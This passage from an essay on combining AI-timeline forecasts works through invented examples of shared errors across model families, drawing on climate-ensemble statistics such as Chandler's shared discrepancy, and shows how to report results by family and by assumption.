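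How much it should narrow depends on how accurate the observation is. Suppose a model produces 1,000 runs of three kinds (the numbers are invented):

| Speedup from AI now | SAR date | Runs | Exact filter | Filter that allows for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2034 | 600 | 0% | 19% |
| 1.3 times | 2030 | 360 | 0% | 56% |
| 1.7 times | 2027 | 40 | 100% | 25% |

The exact filter keeps only the 40 fast runs, so the forecast becomes 2027 with no uncertainty. The last column assumes that METR would have been a quarter as likely to report its result if the true speedup were 1.3, and a twentieth as likely if it were 1.1. The runs then count as 40, 90 and 30, so the median moves from 2034 to 2030 rather than 2027. When a result was very unlikely beforehand, even a modest chance of measurement error can make it more likely to be wrong than right. METR's range is wide enough for this to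 matter, although its redacted evidence may justify more confidence than the public figures do.

Filtering also assumes that the right answer is among the model's runs. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model's equations, which gave the observation a 4% chance, and put the other 10% on an alternative that gave it a 30% chance. After the observation, confidence in the original equations should fall to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.03), or 55%. Filtering instead treats those equations as certain, however badly they predicted the observation, and takes its answer from the model's most extreme runs.

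Lifland and colleagues also tried adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May. This moved the dates later, because runs that reached 1.7 by November had typically accelerated faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months. The February date is not very secure if one more rough estimate can shift it, and their overall forecasts didn't simply adopt it.

Not everyone who accepted METR's findings accepted the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warns that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz's reason is that past observations are noisy, and in exponential growth a small change in the rate of acceleration can move a date a long way.

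## A worked combination with an error common to all models

When several forecasts share an error, as those from the August methods seem to have done, the differences between them don't reveal it. A forecaster can still allow for it by adding a separate term of a stated size to the combination. The example below does this for eight imaginary models with invented dates, families and error sizes, so only the method applies to real forecasts.

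### One event and one set of inputs

Each model has to give a date for the automation of 99% of AI research tasks at a leading AI company, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

The models should also start from the same inputs, as climate models do in CMIP's scenario runs. Every team would get one file with the leading company's computing power, spending and research staff for each year to 2050, along with automation assumptions such as the share of research tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. Each team would run its model once with its own inputs and once with the common ones. If two models are six years apart with their own inputs and two years apart with the common ones, roughly four of the six years come from the inputs and two from the equations. Measurements may help to settle the differences in inputs.

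AI modellers could also copy CMIP's idealised experiments, for instance by doubling the growth rate of compute from one year to the next and reporting how far each model's forecast date moves.

Public tools already allow part of this. *AI Futures Model* links to an interactive website where readers can replace the builders' guesses with their own and make the time-horizon trend exponential or slower. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE also have public web versions with adjustable inputs, and Thomas Kwa's model is small enough for another team to rebuild from the published equations. Running them all from one file would still take some adjustment, because GATE measures automation across the whole economy instead of in AI research, and biological anchors could use the common compute path but has no input for the automation assumptions.

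Common inputs bring the dates closer together without making them more accurate. If the compute path in the file is too steep, every model will give a date that is too early. The experiment replaces disagreement about inputs with an error common to all the models, so the forecaster has to add uncertainty about the path back in afterwards.

### Splitting the error into three parts

Suppose eight models have been through such an experiment. Five descend from one original model, two from another, and one has no relatives.

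| Family | Dates | Family mean |
|---|---|---|
| A, five models | 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2032 | 2029.6 |
| B, two models | 2032, 2034 | 2033.0 |
| C, one model | 2035 | 2035.0 |

The simple average is 2031.1. Now write each forecast as

forecast = truth + common error + family error + own error

All eight models share the common error, models in the same family share a family error, and each model also has its own error. We assume these errors are independent, with means of zero and standard deviations of 3, 2 and 2 years respectively. Their variances are 9, 4 and 4, which add up to 17, so a single model is typically wrong by √17, or about 4.1 years.

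To find the expected spread, take the models two at a time. The variance among a set of forecasts equals half the squared difference between two of them, averaged over all pairs. The common error cancels in every pair. Two models from one family also share their family error, so only their own errors separate them, and half their squared difference averages 4. For models from different families it averages 4 + 4, or 8. Eight models make 28 pairs, of which 11 are within a family and 17 are not:

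expected variance = (11 × 4 + 17 × 8)/28 = 6.4

The expected spread is therefore √6.4, or about 2.5 years, which matches the standard deviation of the eight dates in the table. An analyst who assumed the models were independent would divide this spread by √8 and report an error of 0.9 years in the average.

The actual error is much larger. The common error enters the average in full. Family A has five-eighths of the weight, so its family error has a variance of (5/8)² × 4 in the average, and the other families follow the same rule. The eight own errors partly cancel:

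variance of the average = 9 + 4 × (5² + 2² + 1²)/8² + 4/8 = 9 + 1.9 + 0.5 = 11.4

The square root is 3.4 years, nearly four times the analyst's figure. By this measure, the eight models are equivalent to about 17/11.4, or 1.5, independent models.

An obvious remedy is to give each family a third of the weight. The family errors then contribute 4/3, or 1.3. The own errors contribute slightly more than before, because the single model in family C now has a third of the weight to itself:

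variance = 9 + 4/3 + (4/5 + 4/2 + 4/1)/9 = 9 + 1.3 + 0.8 = 11.1

This lowers the error only from 3.4 to 3.3 years. Better weights exist, and more models would help a little, but neither changes the result much:

| Combination | Common | Family | Own | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model equal | 9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.37 years |
| Every family equal | 9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.33 years |
| Best possible weights (42%, 33%, 25%) | 9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 3.32 years |
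| Unlimited models in the same three families | 9 | 1.3 | 0 | 3.21 years |
| Unlimited families | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 years |

Reweighting the models cannot remove the common error, because weights that sum to 1 carry all of it into the average. Halving the common error to 1.5 years would reduce the error of the family-weighted average to 2.1 years. Checking an assumption that every model uses is therefore far more useful here than building a ninth model.

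Weighting by family is still worthwhile because it corrects the date: the average moves from 2031.1 to 2032.5 when family A is no longer counted five times.

The size of the error matters most for the chance of an early or late arrival. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the analyst's version gives an 80% range from 2030.0 to 2032.3 and a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that the event comes after the start of 2035. The family-weighted version has about 5% of its probability before 2027. A forecaster in December 2026 knows the event hasn't happened, and so should remove that part and rescale the rest. The 80% range then runs from 2029.0 to 2036.9, and the chance of arrival after the start of 2035 is 24%.

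### Chandler's shared discrepancy

Climate statisticians have used a term like this for over a decade. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) had already acknowledged that the members of a multi-model ensemble share systematic errors. In *Exploiting strength, discounting weakness* (2013), the statistician Richard Chandler built that fact into a method for combining climate models. The models scatter around a consensus, and the consensus itself differs from the real climate by a shared discrepancy:

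consensus = truth + shared discrepancy
model = consensus + the model's own deviation

This has the same structure as the example, but without the separate layer for families. Chandler's version also includes random variation in the weather, both in the models and in the real climate.

*Rewarding strength, discounting weakness* (Chandler, 2010), a talk on an earlier form of the method, criticised ordinary weighting as heuristic because different schemes give different results and no model is best at everything. In Chandler's framework, the weights follow from the stated sizes of the errors and depend partly on how far the models collectively tend to differ from reality. The framework also gives weights to observations and prior knowledge.

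The shared discrepancy makes a large difference when a forecaster has evidence from outside the ensemble. Suppose an unrelated method gives 2040 for the event, with a typical error of 5 years (a variance of 25). The best combination weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so the ensemble gets 25/(25 + 11.1), or 69%, and the combined date is 2034.8. The analyst who ignored the dependence would use a variance of 0.8 for the ensemble, give it 97% of the weight and get 2031.4. A common error thus doesn't change the models' weights relative to one another, but it lowers their combined weight relative to other evidence. Even an unlimited number of model families would get only 25/34, or 74%.

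Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, make a similar comparison with an earlier method that had no shared discrepancy. That method takes the truth-plus-error view and multiplies the models' weight by the number of models. Sansom and colleagues call its assumption that precision grows without limit as models are added "unsupportable". *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) draws the same distinction, between model uncertainty (how the models differ from one another) and model inadequacy (what they all lack).

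Some statistical methods for model comparisons estimate only the consensus. *From Many to One* (Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion, 2021) combines nine teams' estimates of how much carbon dioxide the land and oceans release and absorb, which is very hard to measure directly. The method gives more weight to teams whose estimates vary less, and it can allow for related teams if experts say which ones are related. Its interval describes where the consensus lies. In the example of the eight models, the family-weighted average is typically within 1.4 years of the consensus but 3.3 years from the truth, so anyone who publishes an interval should state whether it is for the consensus or the truth.

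Sansom and colleagues also show how observations can correct a shared error rather than only allow for it. They look for a relationship across the models between present climate and future warming, then use it to estimate future warming from the observed climate. For winter temperatures in the Arctic, this lowered the projections by more than 2 °C in some places. In AI forecasting, the models' average estimate might be that AI now speeds up research 1.2 times, and each 0.1 increase in that estimate might correspond to a date one year earlier. If the measured speedup were 1.5, the combined date would move three years earlier, possibly to before any model's date, which no weighted average with positive weights could produce. This works only if the relationship holds in reality as well as in the models. Sansom and colleagues require a physical reason to believe that it does, and a relationship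 that appears across AI models merely because they share an equation would not meet that standard.

### Where the size of the common error could come from

The 3 years in the example need a source, and past misses are one possibility. Chandler suggests taking the squared difference between the observed past climate and the models' consensus, then enlarging it for the future. If a consensus of AI models had missed an earlier milestone by two years, the variance would be 4. Doubling it for a more distant event would give 8, or a typical error of 2.8 years. Sansom and colleagues object that a single miss provides very limited information and could be a fluke.

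AI forecasters don't have a clear example of a wrong forecast for full automation, but they have corrected inputs that their models share. Those corrections moved the Full Takeoff Model's date by almost six years, which is evidence that errors in shared inputs can be large. The shift is weaker evidence about today's models, which use newer measurements.

It also matters whether a past error is likely to last. *Multi-model ensembles for ecosystem prediction* (2017) divides the shared discrepancy into a long-term part that stays constant and a short-term part that fades. A few months of benchmark scores mostly reflect the short-term part. An incorrect assumption that AI will eventually do every research task would be a long-term error, and might not show in any score until automation stalled.

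A forecaster who has no record of past misses can set the common error at a multiple of the ensemble spread. Sansom and colleagues do this, and cite a suggested multiple of 1.2 for surface temperature. A multiple of 1 would treat reality as just another model. In the example, where the spread is 2.5 years, a multiple of 1.2 gives a common error of 3.0 years. The rule is convenient but risky for AI forecasts. Models that copy one another have a narrower spread, so the rule would make the smallest allowance for common error in ensembles of near-copies, which need the largest.

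Deliberately changing a shared assumption is probably the best method where models are easy to rerun. If an assumption has probability p of being wrong, and correcting it would move every date by d years, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d². The example could have two such assumptions:

| Possible mistake | Probability | Effect on the date | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute will grow more slowly than in the common file | 25% | 6 years later | 0.25 × 0.75 × 36 = 6.75 |
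| AI speeds up research more than the models assume | 50% | 3 years earlier | 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25 |

If the two mistakes are independent, their variances add up to 9, which gives the standard deviation of 3 years. Their average effects cancel here, since one moves the date 1.5 years later and the other 1.5 years earlier. When they don't cancel, which is usually the case, the forecaster has to move the central date as well as widen the range.

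In *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) call the error that modellers can find by such experiments *internal discrepancy*. The rest, *external discrepancy*, comes from what the model can't represent, and experts have to judge its size with whatever data they have. For AI, experts should be asked about the consensus, because their doubts about individual models would also include family errors and each model's own error. An expert who sees a 20% chance that the consensus is wrong by more than four years implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 years, if the error is normally distributed. The best people to ask would be experts who built none of the models.

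The AI Futures forecasters already make this kind of adjustment by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved the model's median later and raised its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the median and widened the range in both directions. In terms of the error model, Lifland's adjustment corresponds to a common error that makes dates too early on average, and Kokotajlo's to one with a mean of zero.

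### The objection that the number is a guess

All these methods involve judgment. A critic could fairly say that the final range depends more on the 3 years assumed for the common error than on the eight models' results, because the common error accounts for 9 of the 11.1 units of variance in the family-weighted average. Someone who wanted a particular conclusion could choose the 3-year figure to suit it.

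But leaving the number out is also a choice, because it sets the common error to zero. Zero is much harder to defend than 3 for models that share equations, data and advisers. Suppose the right figure really is 3 years. The table shows how often a stated 80% range around the family-weighted average would contain the true date with different guesses:

| Guess for the common error | Stated typical error | How often the "80%" range is right |
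|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 years | 42% |
| 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 58% |
| 3 years | 3.3 years | 80% |
| 6 years | 6.2 years | 98% |

A guess of half the right size still does considerably better than a guess of zero. A guess of twice the right size is safe but nearly useless, because its 80% range is almost 16 years wide. A forecaster therefore shouldn't choose a huge number just to avoid being wrong.

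Dent and colleagues take the same position. They give the example of adding 10% to a model's error to allow for its structural flaws, and consider even this simple step "much better than ignoring external discrepancy completely". *Calibration of Complex Computer Simulators using Likelihood Emulation* (2014) found that fitting a model to data became unsatisfactory when its users ignored the discrepancy or specified it poorly. Otherwise, changing the size of the discrepancy had relatively little effect on the fitted output, which suggested that the estimate needn't be very precise. AI forecasts probably need a more careful estimate, because observations constrained the fitted model's output. A forecast of full automation has no such observations, so an error in the estimated discrepancy goes almost directly into the forecast's range.

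Chandler accepts that some subjective judgments are inevitable, and argues that a framework that states them makes the analysis more transparent. A reader who thinks a common error of 3 years is too large can substitute 2 and quickly get a typical error of 2.5 years. They couldn't do this if the forecast left out the common error or mixed it into an unexplained adjustment. Publishing results for several sizes of common error, as in the table, also makes it harder to choose a size just to get a striking result.

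### Reporting by family and by assumption

A single combined range doesn't show which models and assumptions produced it. Britain's climate projections show why that matters. *Controls on projected climate extremes in two regional ensembles for the UK* compares 11 variants of the Hadley Centre's model with a European ensemble of many models. The two ensembles were about equally biased for the past but diverged in the future. For some measures their ranges didn't overlap, although each was wide. A user who saw only one ensemble would not have known the other existed. Chandler (2025), in *Interpreting multimodel ensembles*, describes applying the framework to the same two sets of projections. Allowing for related models and shared discrepancies reconciled the substantial differences between them, both in the projected climate and in its uncertainty.

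For AI forecasts, the first table to publish is the one with the dates by family. The next leaves out each family in turn and gives equal weight to those that remain:

| Families included | Combined date | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2032.5 | 3.3 years |
| Without A | 2034.0 | 3.5 years |
| Without B | 2032.3 | 3.5 years |
| Without C | 2031.3 | 3.4 years |

A test of the result's stability should leave out whole families of models. Dropping all of family A moves the simple average of all eight models by two and a half years, whereas dropping any single model moves it by about half a year at most, which makes the result look very stable. Neither test can reveal the common error, because the remaining models all share it.

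That requires results for each shared assumption. The table below uses the two assumptions from earlier, with hypothetical results from rerunning each family's models. The shifts differ between families, but they average the six and three years given earlier.

| Case | Probability | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions right | 37.5% | 2029.6 | 2033.0 | 2035.0 | 2032.5 |
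| Stronger research speedup | 37.5% | 2028.1 | 2030.0 | 2030.5 | 2029.5 |
| Slower compute | 12.5% | 2033.6 | 2039.0 | 2043.0 | 2038.5 |
| Both changes | 12.5% | 2032.1 | 2036.0 | 2038.5 | 2035.5 |

The average over the four cases is still 2032.5, but a reader can now see that a date after 2035 depends mainly on slower compute. If the cases formed two distant groups, as the fast and slow growth models do, the forecaster should leave them separate. Within each row, the family errors and the models' own errors leave a typical error of about 1.4 years. A forecaster should also allow for shared mistakes that nobody has thought of. An allowance of 2 years for those raises the typical error to 2.5 years.

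A choice of equation can also have its own rows. METR (2026), in a July analysis of how much AI speeds up researchers, combines code and other work using a Cobb-Douglas function, similar to the one the AI Futures Project assumes for labour and compute. It also considers a more general function in which code and other work are harder to substitute for each other. If each kind of work matters equally, AI increases code output tenfold, and everything else stays fixed, Cobb-Douglas raises research output by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The general function with an elasticity of 0.5 raises it by a factor of only 1.8, and even unlimited code could at most double it. If several models use Cobb-Douglas, their agreement on a large speedup depends on that function, and the report should give the result under both.

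A common error affects some conclusions less than it affects dates. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may disagree about the amount of damage but agree on which of three interventions works best. In the error model, if a common error makes every date three years too early both with and without a policy, the error cancels when each model compares the two dates. It doesn't cancel if it comes from a shared assumption about how the policy works, so the comparison also needs a row for that assumption.

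Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the evidence and the level of confidence behind each assumption, so that modellers know what to revise when new evidence arrives. With the table above, a forecaster can make a revision in a few lines of arithmetic, without rerunning any of the eight models. Suppose a new measurement is three times as likely if AI speeds up research more than the models assume. The probability of the stronger speedup rises from 50% to 75%, which moves the combined date from 2032.5 to 2031.8, and readers can see which assumption caused the change.
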